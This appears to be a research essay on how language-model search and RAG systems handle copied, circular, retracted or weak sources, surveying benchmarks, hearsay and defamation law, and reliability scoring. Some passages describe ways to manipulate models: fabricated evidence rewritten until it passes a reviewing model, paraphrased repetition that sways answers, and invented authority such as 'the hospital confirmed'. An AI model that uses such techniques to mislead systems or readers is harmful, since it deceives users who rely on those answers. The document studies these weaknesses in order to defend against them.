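A model could do well on the main test without following any citations, by noticing that one page's claim is labeled as a guess. To tell whether models were using the citations or this cue, Jiao and colleagues built 100 pairs of scenarios in which every page had the same neutral style. The two versions in each pair differed only in where two citations pointed. The pages led back to a single registry entry in one version and to two entries that did not cite each other in the other.

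Only three of the twelve models responded strongly to the number of origins. GPT-5.5 called the claim established in 4 of the single-origin cases and 93 of the two-origin cases. o3 and Opus showed smaller but still large differences. Opus accepted the claim in only half of the two-origin cases, which isn't clearly a fault, since two independent entries can both be unreliable. In a separate test, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the claim in 18 of the single-origin cases and 99 of the two-origin cases.

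Haiku had laundered only 2% of the claims in the main test, but here it accepted 68 of 100 claims that had one origin. Sonnet accepted 53. Both models had therefore accepted fewer claims in the main test because of how the weak origin was worded, not because of the shape of the citation chain. When the researchers rewrote the registry entries as personal guesses, no model accepted more than 4 of 100 claims, even when the claims had two separate origins.

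This limits what we can infer about the web from the low laundering rates, because someone who fabricates a page has no reason to label it a guess. A model that relies on such labels will discount an honest forum user's guess but not the false claim that a company has 850 employees.

The link test also shows a risk in excluding weak sources. In a pilot with 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini laundered 2 claims and Haiku none when the search results included the original page with its caveat. When the results contained only the confident copies, GPT-4o-mini laundered 23 and Haiku 5. A filter that judged pages one at a time would probably reject an anonymous forum post but keep four polished pages that had copied it, removing the only sign that the claim was weak. A rule that vetted whole chains would reject the copies too, but only if it could trace them to the post.

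### Recognising the problem and answering anyway

Many of the models that laundered claims could identify the weak origin when asked directly. GPT-4o labelled 97 of the 100 weak-origin scenarios correctly but laundered 72 when it answered. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled all 100 correctly and laundered 29. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering helped only a little, reducing the number of scenarios GPT-4o-mini laundered from 96 to 89.

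More information about the citation chain didn't necessarily help either. In a subset of 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini laundered the claim in 22 when given a full map of which page cited which, and in 6 when given a list of the origins. It stopped entirely only when given a conclusion, either the type of source or how strongly it was entitled to assert the claim.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* describes a similar gap in twelve open-weight models, on tasks with unambiguous answers. Each model first checked a proposed solution to a logic problem. In a separate conversation, it then tried to solve the problem itself with the same proposal in its input. Models adopted 93% to 100% of the invalid solutions they had correctly rejected.

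Stronger models can have this gap as well. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models count two publications from one clinical trial as two studies. In one example, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, called STRIVE, produced a main report and a later analysis of the same patients. A separate trial, ARISE, tested the drug on other people. When GPT-5.5 had to choose whether the later STRIVE analysis or ARISE was independent of the main STRIVE report, it chose ARISE in all ten attempts. But when it had to judge the overall evidence for the drug in separate calls, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration in all five.

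GPT-5.5 gave the same pattern of answers for an asthma drug and a kidney drug. It handled exact repeats correctly every time, so its errors came from papers that add something new but draw on the same patients. In each of two later examples, telling it to combine the evidence by trial reduced the error from four in five to none in five, and it still credited the independent trial. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the error every time with or without the instruction.

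GPT-5.5 laundered nothing in LaunderBench but double-counted in every case in the medical study, and the two tasks differ in several ways. In LaunderBench, the citations are explicit, the origin is plainly poor, and the model is asked how well established the answer is. In the medical study, the origin is a respectable trial, and the model fills in a form with a box for independent corroboration. It seems that a model can discount a bad source and still count a good one twice. Double-counting is usually less harmful than laundering, because the claim may well be true, but it gives a doctor the impression that two groups of patients improved when only one did. Krishna and colleagues tested this contrast in isolation on only five drugs or treatments, and the repeated calls used identical inputs, so "five out of five" shows consistency more than generality.

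### Handing over a label

If a model can judge a source in one step but doesn't use that judgment in the next, a designer can try to pass that judgment on. Jiao and colleagues had one model read the pages and write a short briefing. A second step produced the answer from the briefing alone.

With an ordinary briefing, the doubt usually disappeared. GPT-4o, working from its own summary, called 76 of 100 weak-origin claims established. When it also received the label it had assigned to the source, that number fell to 3. GPT-4o-mini's own labels helped much less, reducing the number from 96 to 73, because most of them were wrong.

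The researchers then gave labels from Claude Opus to four OpenAI models that laundered heavily without labels. In 400 answers to weak-origin questions, the four models never called the claim established, and they accepted all 384 well-sourced controls. gpt-5-mini's labels worked equally well on the weak-origin claims. A fixed English sentence worked as well as a structured data field, as long as no model rewrote the verdict before it reached the answering model. When Opus instead described the source's reliability in free prose, its additional caveats led the answering models to accept only 344 of the 384 controls.

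The answering models followed wrong labels as closely as correct ones. GPT-4.1-mini mislabelled 41 of the 100 weak-origin scenarios as having independent sources. Of the 164 answers that four models wrote from those labels, 159 presented the claim as established, compared with none of the 236 answers written from correct labels.

Here the claim stayed in, and a separate step decided how strongly the answer could assert it. The answering model had to follow that decision. This is an alternative to excluding evidence that a model weighs badly, which premise 3 assumes is necessary. Software outside the model can enforce a label more strictly than a prompt can. The arrangement does support the idea behind the premise, that someone other than the answering model should judge the source, but it also makes that judge a single point of failure.

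Jiao and colleagues tried 20 models as labellers, and nine made no mistakes, including several cheap ones. Mistral-7B also caught every weak origin, but it called nearly everything weak and approved only 1 of the 96 controls. The labels had no category for a single good source that other pages repeat, such as a museum's own page about its opening hours, so the researchers added a count of independent sources to the version they released. They did not test reports containing several claims, or pages written to fool the labeller.

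### How far the LaunderBench results extend

The exact laundering rates depend heavily on who wrote the scenarios. The five commercial models that laundered often averaged 67% on the original set, but 31% on a smaller set written by o3 and 39% on one written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen2.5-32B fell from 70 in 100 to 2 in 30. The ten commercial models still split into the same good and bad groups when the author changed. Opus and GPT-5.5, two of the best performers, had helped to make the original test, which could have favoured them, but they also did well on the other two authors' scenarios.

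A larger limitation is that LaunderBench always shows which page cites which. Most rewritten news stories don't cite their source, so a system that retrieves them must first work out which story copied which.

The researchers assembled 20 real cases of circular reporting, including a hoax that credited Alan MacMasters with inventing the electric toaster. Given only pages that repeated the claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 false or unsupported claims as established, and Opus presented 1. Adding a page that explained where the claim came from reduced these counts to 1 and 0. But Opus had learned about some of the hoaxes in training, so its score partly reflects knowledge of famous mistakes, which wouldn't help with recent events.

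### Repetition, layout and borrowed authority

Other experiments have tested which features of a page influence models when nobody asks them about sources. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with about nine web documents for each. On a sample of 200 questions, Naphade recorded a model's answer without documents and then added up to ten documents that opposed it. The documents were distinct in one condition and paraphrases of a single document in the other.

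| Model | Changed its answer after distinct documents | Changed its answer after paraphrases of one document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

An ideal reader would give the paraphrases no more weight than the one document they came from. For Llama, distinct documents were more effective than paraphrases when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. The effect weakened when the model started with one document on each side, though in smaller models it didn't always disappear.

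These models are older or smaller, and Naphade removed web addresses and dates, so the models had less information than a search tool normally provides. Some of the paraphrases' extra persuasiveness could also come from cleaner prose, since a language model wrote them, while the distinct documents were paragraphs scraped from the web, most of which the study rated as weak. Still, any publisher can exploit the effect by posting the same argument ten times in different words.

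One remedy is to combine everything from the same source into a single record before the model reads it. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, tested the effect of grouping sources incorrectly. They used the same 160 words of evidence for one side of a question, in the same order, and compared the probabilities that four small open models assigned to two prepared answers. Splitting one source into four records raised the probability of the supported answer by 10 to 33 percentage points, and merging four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32.

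Part of this effect came from the extra headings and identifiers that four records need. When Liu and colleagues gave both versions the same number of slots and the same length, the effect kept its direction in every comparison but shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points. Another test used advertising for fictional products, with one campaign brief rewritten in four genres. Presenting the rewrites as separate records helped the campaign with three models and hurt it slightly with Mistral-7B. Order could matter even more. With Qwen3-8B, separating four independent sources added 41 points of influence in one order and removed 50 in the reverse order.

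If a designer lets one of these models weigh the sources, page layout will therefore determine much of the result. Grouping by source is better, but someone has to supply the groups. Liu and colleagues prove that no program can always recover the groups from the text, because the same words can appear on pages with different histories.

Models also respond to sources that a text merely mentions. In the arithmetic trials of *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, a user suggested a wrong answer, either as a personal belief or as the reading on "my calculator". All nine models adopted the wrong answer more often in the calculator version, with a median difference of about 18 percentage points. Nobody had used a calculator, and the models couldn't check. If web text works the same way, a writer could make a claim more persuasive by adding "the hospital confirmed the figure", even if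 the hospital hadn't.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, went further and fabricated whole bodies of evidence. One model drafted support for a false news claim, a second flagged anything that conflicted with known facts, and a third rewrote the draft to fix those conflicts. The researchers then asked several models to rate their belief in the claim from 1 to 5. GPT-5's average rating for the subtlest falsehoods rose from 1.9 with no evidence to 3.9 with evidence that had gone through three rounds of revision. Across all models and difficulty levels, belief scores rose by an average of 93%.

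This is weaker support for a gate than it first appears, because human experts also found 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, and believing convincing evidence is not a defect in a reader who can't check it. A bigger problem for premise 3 is that the reviewing model in this experiment did roughly what a gatekeeper would do, and the process kept rewriting the evidence to pass its review. A gate that judges pages by their plausibility would let much of this material through. Wan and colleagues had more success with a model that looked for signs of an intent to deceive and issued a warning before the main model gave its rating. The warning, again, changed the weight of the evidence without removing it.

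### When to exclude and when to weigh

The evidence for a gate is strongest when a cheap model reads the pages and another model sees only its summary. In the handoff test, the four OpenAI models dropped the doubts attached to 76% to 96% of the weak claims when they worked from their own unlabelled briefings. A better model at the end of the pipeline can't restore a qualification it never received, just as the main model in the factory-fire example couldn't restore "so far". Designers of such pipelines should check sources before the first model summarizes them or require a fixed label in the summary.

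Weighing pages looks better than excluding them when a strong model sees the pages and their links and answers a person. GPT-5.5 laundered no weak claims and accepted 96% of the good ones, so excluding pages could only have removed information. On medical evidence, the same model had to be told to group papers by trial, but excluding the second STRIVE paper would have been the wrong fix because it contains findings that the first does not.

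How much the choice matters depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose a service receives 1,000 questions, 100 of the claims it finds have a weak origin, and the LaunderBench rates apply.

| Set-up | Weak claims stated as established (of 100) | Good claims doubted or withheld (of 900) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 96 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a gate run by Mistral-7B | 0 | about 890 |
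| GPT-4o-mini with gpt-5-mini's labels | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0 | about 75 |

The crude gate in the second row prevents 96 false assurances and loses about 890 good answers, so it is worth using only if a false assurance does more than nine times as much harm as a lost answer. That might be true for an insurer whose software pays insurance claims automatically, but it plainly isn't for someone curious about the age of a town. The gate is more useful when more claims have weak origins. If half of the 1,000 claims did, it would prevent 480 false assurances and lose about 495 good answers, and it would be worth using if a false assurance did even slightly more harm than a lost answer.

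The zeros in the third row come from a benchmark with visible citations and nobody trying to cheat, so a labeller in real use would do worse. But the gap between the second and third rows is so wide that a designer would probably gain more by improving how the system judges sources than by deciding whether a bad rating should exclude a page or lower its weight.

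## Reporting what a page says and asserting that it is true

The LaunderBench labels set how strongly a model could state a claim, and the most common way to state a claim weakly is to attribute it. A model that writes "the site says 12 were injured" reports what the website says without asserting how many people were hurt. If attribution is enough, a designer could accept that relayed claims are nested and that models weigh them badly, and still see no need to vet every document, because the system would never assert that what the documents say is true.

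### Words offered only to show that someone said them

Courts have long allowed something similar. In *Subramaniam v Public Prosecutor* (1956), the Privy Council heard an appeal from Malaya. StudyBuddy Pro's summary of the case for law students gives the facts. Security forces had found a wounded rubber tapper with twenty live rounds in his belt, for which he could have been sentenced to death. He pleaded duress, saying that terrorists had captured him and that he was acting under their threats. When he tried to testify about what they had told him, the trial judge excluded the testimony as hearsay.

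The Privy Council allowed his appeal because he was offering evidence of the threats to prove "not the truth of the statement, but the fact that it was made". His defence depended on whether he had reasonably feared immediate death, and a threat can cause that fear even if the people making it don't mean it.

Subramaniam still had to persuade the court that the terrorists had threatened him. He had heard them himself, and the prosecution could cross-examine him about it. He could not have avoided the hearsay rule just by beginning his sentences with "they told me", because the rule depends on what the words are used to prove. The state lost on that point in *Smith v. Arizona*, where it argued that an absent analyst's findings were merely the basis of an expert's opinion.

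When a model relays a claim from a page, the user's question determines whether the claim serves as a report of what the page says or as evidence that it is true. If a factory's press officer asks what websites are reporting about a fire there, "the site says 12 were injured" is a complete answer even if the true number is 20. If a worker's sister asks how many people were hurt, she will take the same sentence as evidence that 12 people were hurt, which is the use that makes a statement hearsay.

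### Three ways to write the answer

| Wording | What the system vouches for | What it must check first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "12 were injured" | The number | That the whole chain behind the number is reliable enough, or that independent evidence, such as a hospital's list, confirms it |
| "The site says 12 were injured" | What the page contains | The page itself, including any qualifier attached to the number |
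| "The site says a spokesperson said 12 were injured" | What the page contains, including whom it credits | The page itself, and that it mentions the spokesperson |

Even the cautious wordings can be false. In the factory-fire example, the main model saw only a summary, and the helper model that wrote it had dropped "so far", so "the site says 12 were injured" would misreport the page. If the second site had changed "a spokesperson said 12" to "12", then "the site says a spokesperson said 12 were injured" would also misreport the page, even though a spokesperson did say it. A model that learned about the spokesperson from the original article should cite that article.

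When the page does mention the spokesperson, including that detail takes hardly any extra checking, since one comparison with the page covers everything. It also tells the reader who gave the number. But the site has to stay in the sentence. "A spokesperson said 12 were injured" vouches for the reporter's hearing and the second site's rewriting as well as the copy. Writers shorten attributions like this all the time, and each cut adds a layer that the system now vouches for. Under Rule 805 every hearsay layer would need its own exception, whereas full attribution leaves the system answerable only for its report of the page. (LaunderBench's answer policy is stricter, and would require a hedge for a relayed number like this one.)

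### What citation checks test

Most evaluations of citations test only that outermost layer. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) tested 14 models as research agents that search the web and write reports with links, using research questions from a pool of 130. A program paired each sentence with its link and fetched the page. The researchers then scored whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic, and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence.

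| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

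Onweller and colleagues call the last score "factual accuracy" and the test behind it "Fact Check". These names are misleading because the judge, another model, compares the sentence only with the cited page. A report that cited Germain's page for his hot-dog title would pass.

The scoring may also be somewhat harsh. The program applies a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and the judge fails unclear cases. The judge also compares each sentence with one page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combines two pages could fail against both. Still, a reader who clicked a link in one of these reports would nearly always reach a relevant page, but would often find that it did not support the sentence.

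Onweller and colleagues limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls, such as searches and page visits. As the limit rose, the share of supported sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, an average drop of 42 percentage points. Links and relevance stayed above 92%. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, declined slowly between 10 and 100, and lost another 20 points between 100 and 150. They suspect information overload. Another possible explanation is that a model with more pages writes more sentences that combine them, which this test would penalise.

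A page also has to exist before anyone can compare it with a claim. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 5% to 18% of the links from ten systems were dead. The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy from any date for 3% to 13% of all links. The researchers classified these as invented, though some may be real pages that the archive never saved. A link-checking tool reduced dead links to under 1% for three models, but a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

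Rao and colleagues also gather earlier figures on whether cited pages support the claims. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang found in 2023 that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences from AI search engines. On DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 benchmark, citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% across systems, assuming that the links worked. On DRACO, a 2026 benchmark, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. These evaluations used different systems and definitions, so the numbers don't show a trend.

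An answer can also be true without support from its links. Oumi, an AI start-up, analysed Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), 91% of the answers were correct, but the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct ones. At those rates, about 510 of every 1,000 answers would be correct but fail a citation check.

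### Readers who believe it anyway

Someone who reads "the site says 12 were injured" may remember only the number. Few people click the links, so the attribution is the only warning most readers get.

The mock jurors' scepticism about hearsay witnesses suggests a partial reply, but they watched a person repeat someone else's account, while a chatbot's reader sees only a few words of attribution at the start of a sentence. Naming the site alone probably does little to make readers sceptical. "One site says 12, but it doesn't say where the number came from" should do more, because the reader learns what is wrong with the evidence. This is a guess, since none of the jurors were reading a chatbot's answer.

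### Accurate sentences that mislead

Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, argue that an answer can match its sources line by line and still mislead a patient. They put 178 health queries to Google's AI Overviews and the search engine Perplexity. Some of the queries concerned 13 diagnoses that medical researchers largely regard as controversial. Both systems always mentioned the controversy when the query was just the name of the condition. When the query was for the condition's symptoms, which presupposes that the condition exists, Google mentioned the controversy 56% of the time and Perplexity 69%.

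Other queries asked about the complications of 28 medical procedures. Only 4% of Google's answers and 5% of Perplexity's gave statistics on how rare they were. Another answer reported that many patients choose a double mastectomy for personal reasons, such as wanting to keep the cancer from returning. The cited source made clear that, except in high-risk patients with certain mutations, the operation is no better at preventing recurrence than less invasive surgery.

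Neither adding "according to the clinic" nor vetting the clinic's page, which was fine, would make that sentence less misleading. The objection therefore counts against vetting every document as much as against attribution.

Part of the reply is to set a stricter standard for faithful reports. A system could check whether the page's author would accept the sentence as a fair account of the page, and the mastectomy sentence would fail. This check wouldn't help with the disputed diagnoses if the system had retrieved only pages that list symptoms. The system would have to search for disagreement that the user hadn't asked about. Wong and colleagues consider the complaint that this is patronising, since a patient who asks about complications may already know the benefits. They answer that people tend to search for what they already believe, and that specialists can use separate tools.

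They also consider giving patients only links. They agree that ordinary search was better than the AI systems they tested, but point out that many patients can't make sense of a dozen technical pages. Their evidence is limited because they designed the queries to expose these faults, GPT-4o did most of the judging, and both search systems have changed since.

### Papers that journals have withdrawn

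A retracted paper still contains its claims, so "the paper reports that the treatment works" remains accurate after the journal has withdrawn it. MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to an extract on beSpacific, Consensus referred to 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17, Perplexity to 11 and Elicit to 5, and none of the tools mentioned a retraction. *AI misuse of retracted literature* describes a similar test with 93 questions about stem-cell research. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted articles, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek just one. DeepSeek may not have been more careful, because a system can't repeat a paper it never finds, and ChatGPT was the best of the three at finding the article in question.

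Models can't be relied on to identify retracted papers from training alone. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 high-profile retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, they wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted. A test on 34,070 sound articles produced only 55 false alarms.

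A system can have a retraction in its records and still omit it from its answer. Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, found tools that flagged a paper as retracted in their search results and then summarised it without mentioning the retraction. Several chatbots also gave no warning when summarising an uploaded PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages. Tay tried only one or two papers, on models that companies have since replaced.

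This objection is the easiest to answer, because a system can look up whether a paper has been retracted. Tay recommends using Retraction Watch's free database, leaving out retracted papers by default, and attaching the retraction notice when a user has a reason to want such a paper. Excluding these papers is easy to defend because the journal has already judged them and published the result, so no model has to assess their quality. Checking an attribution to a paper should therefore include checking that the paper hasn't been retracted.

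### Repeating an accusation

Attribution gives a speaker much less protection in defamation law. Under the repetition rule, a newspaper that prints "a neighbour says the baker is a thief" is as responsible for the accusation as if it had made the accusation itself, and proving that the neighbour said so is no defence. The neighbour may also be liable, because courts can hold the first speaker responsible for harm from foreseeable repetition, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, contrast a newspaper, which chooses its words and quotations, with a phone company, which carries whatever callers say.

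In May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google responsible for its AI Overviews. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam" after a publisher's name. The resulting overview began with "Yes" and described dubious practices and subscription traps. Its first listed source, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publisher. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a statement even if readers could disprove it with more research, just as a newspaper remains liable when people read only its front page. It ordered Google to stop asserting or spreading most of the claims.

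The ruling supports a check for faithful copying more clearly than it supports vetting the pages. A central reason the court held Google liable was that the overview made claims found in none of the linked pages. The court found that Google could have compared the overview with its sources, and had not done so even after the publishers complained. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) contrasts this with a Berlin decision four days later, about overviews that listed cheap imitations of branded perfumes. Those overviews largely mirrored the ordinary search results and linked every statement to one of them, and the Berlin court did not treat the text as Google's own use of the brands. Because that was a trademark case, it doesn't settle whether Google would be liable for a faithfully copied libel. Google has announced it will appeal the Munich ruling, as Security Management reports.

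American law may be more lenient. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) concludes that whether this protection covers AI output depends heavily on how the system works, and analyses systems that only quote separately from those that write their own text. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case over a false ChatGPT answer. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* explains that the user knew ChatGPT might make things up, so a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken the answer as fact.

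Attribution is meant to help the reader, but the repetition rule in defamation law protects the person accused, who has no say in the answer. Courts also excuse some repetition, such as fair reports of what people said at a trial, because the public has an interest in knowing that they said it. A system should therefore apply stricter checks to accusations against identifiable people and companies, or leave those accusations out. The rule is not a reason to apply the same checks to a claim such as the number of people injured in a fire.

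### When attribution is enough

Attribution is enough when the user wants to know what someone said, as the press officer did. It can also be enough when the user can judge the source better than the system can. A doctor who reads "according to the manufacturer's own trial" knows how much weight to give the claim, and may prefer the attributed claim to a model's assessment of it.

In most other cases, attribution just moves the checking to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep-research mode, one of the systems Rao and colleagues studied, averaged 113 links per question. At two minutes a link, checking one report would take nearly four hours, and more than one link in six would be dead. A user who did all that would still know only whether the pages contained the claims. LG München I made a similar point against Google, saying that the overview would lose much of its value if users had to check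 every link themselves.

A system that expects people to rely on its answers should itself at least compare them with the pages. It should also pass on anything that helps the reader judge the source, including what the source leaves out. If the worker's sister read "one site says 12 so far, but it doesn't say who counted", she still wouldn't know how many people were hurt, but she would know that the number could rise and that she should call the hospital.

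## Trusting classes of sources instead of checking each document

Comparing an answer with a page shows whether the system copied the page correctly, but not whether the page is reliable. Courts seldom investigate reliability directly. The judge who admits the hospital record decides that people usually get statements like the wife's right, without finding out whether she did. The duty to report in *Johnson v. Lutz* is a similar shortcut. A retrieval system can also rate publishers or kinds of statement in advance. Premise 4 is much easier to believe if checking a layer just means looking up a rating.

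### Approved sites and authority scores

The simplest version is a fixed list of sites that the operator allows the system to use. The retriever drops everything else before the model sees it. A hospital might allow only its own guidelines, the national drug regulator and a dozen journals. The check takes almost no computation, and anyone can tell from a page's address whether the system will accept it. Such a list would have excluded Germain's hot-dog ranking, because few operators would include a journalist's personal website.

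An authority score replaces a yes-or-no decision with a number, which might come from experts' ratings of a publisher or from how many other sites link to it. The system can then refuse pages below some minimum, show the model each passage's score, or reduce the attention the model pays to low-scoring text. Accurate scores are hard to assign. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* that reputation scores don't suit obscure publishers and that reputation doesn't necessarily match reliability.

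A whole site can also be too large a unit to trust. OpenAI lets its agents open a web address without asking only if an independent crawler has already found that exact address on the public web, rather than relying on whether the domain seems reputable. This protects privacy, since an address can itself carry a user's private data to whoever runs the site. It doesn't check whether the page is true, so a false page that anyone can find would pass.

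### Sources that rate one another

Hwang and colleagues estimate reliability from how often sources agree, using a method they call RA-RAG, for reliability-aware RAG. Before anyone uses the system, it takes a set of factual questions and answers each one several times, once from each source's documents alone. If a source has nothing relevant, or the model's answer doesn't match the source's text, the system records "I don't know". It then works out the weights:

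1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each question, group the answers that mean the same thing and add up the weights behind each group. The heaviest group wins.
3. Calculate w for each source, the share of its answers that were on the winning side, ignoring every "I don't know".
4. Set the source's new weight to v = N·w − 1, where N is the number of sources, and go back to step 2 until the weights settle.

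N stands in for the number of possible answers, since each source could give a different one. A source that guessed at random among N answers would be right 1/N of the time, and the formula gives it a weight of zero.

When a user asks a question, the system goes down the list from the highest weight until four sources have answered, then takes a weighted vote among them. One of the paper's examples asks when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* starts (the right answer is November 2017). I calculated the last column here from the estimated reliabilities, with N = 6.

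| Source | Answer | Estimated reliability (w) | Weight (6w − 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | I don't know | 0.80 | 3.80 |
| 2 | November 2018 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 3 | November 2017 | 0.89 | 4.34 |
| 4 | I don't know | 0.98 | 4.88 |
| 5 | November 2018 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 6 | I don't know | 0.93 | 4.58 |

2018 would win a simple majority vote by two to one, but 2017 wins the weighted vote by 4.34 to 1.48 (0.56 + 0.92).

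The main tests used artificial sources. Hwang and colleagues took three public sets of questions, generated true and false documents for them, and set each source's probability of being right, along with a 60% chance of covering any question. They used 200 questions from each set to estimate reliability and 1,400 to test the result. RA-RAG performed nearly as well as a version given the true probabilities. With 1,000 sources, GPT-4o-mini was right 76.8% of the time on one set when it stopped at four answers, and 78.0% when it polled every source. Stopping early cut the cost per question from 9.6 cents to less than a tenth of a cent.

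They also tried using the four top-rated sources for every question, whether or not those sources covered it. Accuracy fell eight points, to 68.9%. A short list of approved sites works much like this, so the drop gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a system loses when it relies on such a list and none of the sites, however good, covers the subject.

A smaller test used real sources: 388 claims by one politician and 104 by another that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had judged, and 244 posts from a breaking-news account on X. RA-RAG turned each claim into a yes-or-no question and looked for answers through Google News.

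| Source | Share of claims that were true | RA-RAG's estimate | Claims judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politician A | 16.5% | 17.5% | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 60.6% | 53.9% | 93.2% |
| Account on X | 73.8% | 66.0% | 79.5% |

These are good estimates, but the politicians were an easy case. Journalists write a lot about prominent politicians' disputed claims, and the search may have returned reports of the fact-checkers' own verdicts. The account on X was harder because its posts were recent and had less coverage. PolitiFact also selects claims that seem to need checking, so the 16.5% figure doesn't cover everything Politician A says.

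### When the sources that agree have copied

In the *Shameless* example, source 4 had no answer. Suppose its editors had copied the wrong date from source 2. Source 4 has a weight of 4.88 because of its excellent record. That weight would go to 2018, which would then win by 6.36 to 4.34. A single copied error would reverse the result because the vote weights the copied date by source 4's record on its own work.

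Copying does more damage while the system is still estimating the weights. Suppose two of five sites work independently and are right 90% of the time, while the other three publish identical text that is right 60% of the time. Every site answers every question, and separately written answers never contain the same mistake. In the first round, the three copies always agree, so they win every vote and the system rates them as 100% reliable. It rates each of the good sites by how often it matches the copies, which is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%.

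With N = 5, each copy gets a weight of 5 × 1 − 1 = 4, for a total of 12. The two good sites get 1.7 each, for a total of 3.4. Another round changes nothing, because the copies still win every vote. The system ends up right 60% of the time and confidently ranks the two best sites as the worst.

If the system counted the three copies as one source, the good sites would outvote that source whenever they agreed, and the answers would be right more than 90% of the time. But someone has to discover the copying first, as they would to calculate the effective number of sources.

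Hwang and colleagues' benchmark couldn't reveal the problem of bad sources that agree with one another, since it describes each source only by its reliability and coverage. In one set of tests, up to seven of the nine sources were right only 10% of the time, and RA-RAG held up far better than ordinary RAG. But a method that starts by giving every source an equal vote can recover from a bad majority only if the bad sources often contradict one another, and ten websites that one company runs from one script won't.

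### Scoring the statement itself

*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rates individual statements and ignores who made them. A model first breaks every document into triples of subject, relation and object. A second model checks whether the subject and object are real, then whether the relation between them holds, and gives the triple a credibility score from 0 to 10. In the paper's example, Albert Einstein and the Nobel Prize in Physics are both real, but the claim that he was its first recipient in 1921 is false. The system ranks triples by relevance to the question (weighted 40%) and credibility (60%), then links the best ones into a chain of reasoning for the model that writes the answer.

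The tests used 1,000 questions from each of three collections, and each question required facts from several documents. For each question, the researchers added a false document, written by a language model to support a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of answers from Meta's Llama3-8B that exactly matched the reference. It covers the variant of ReliableRAG that did better with the system's own scores.

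| Set-up | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary RAG, no false document | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary RAG, one false document | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| Document scores in the prompt | 38.5 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
| Low-scoring documents removed | 38.6 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
| ReliableRAG without the scoring step | 37.8 | 30.1 | 17.2 |
| ReliableRAG with a model's scores | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
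| ReliableRAG with ideal scores | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |

ReliableRAG beats the other methods, as Jiang and colleagues emphasise, but with a model's scores it is hardly better than the same system with no scoring, and on one collection it is slightly worse. Most of its advantage over ordinary RAG therefore comes from splitting documents into statements and linking them. Replacing the model's scores with ideal ones would add about 10 to 16 points, so the idea is sound but the scorer is weak. The third and fourth rows are also relevant to premise 3. When both methods used the same kind of scores, excluding low-scoring documents gave almost the same results as just telling the model the scores.

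The scorer's training covers Einstein but not yesterday's fire, so the scorer can't tell whether the fire injured 12 people or 20, both of which are plausible. Hwang and colleagues make this objection to an earlier method that also judged documents by a model's existing knowledge.

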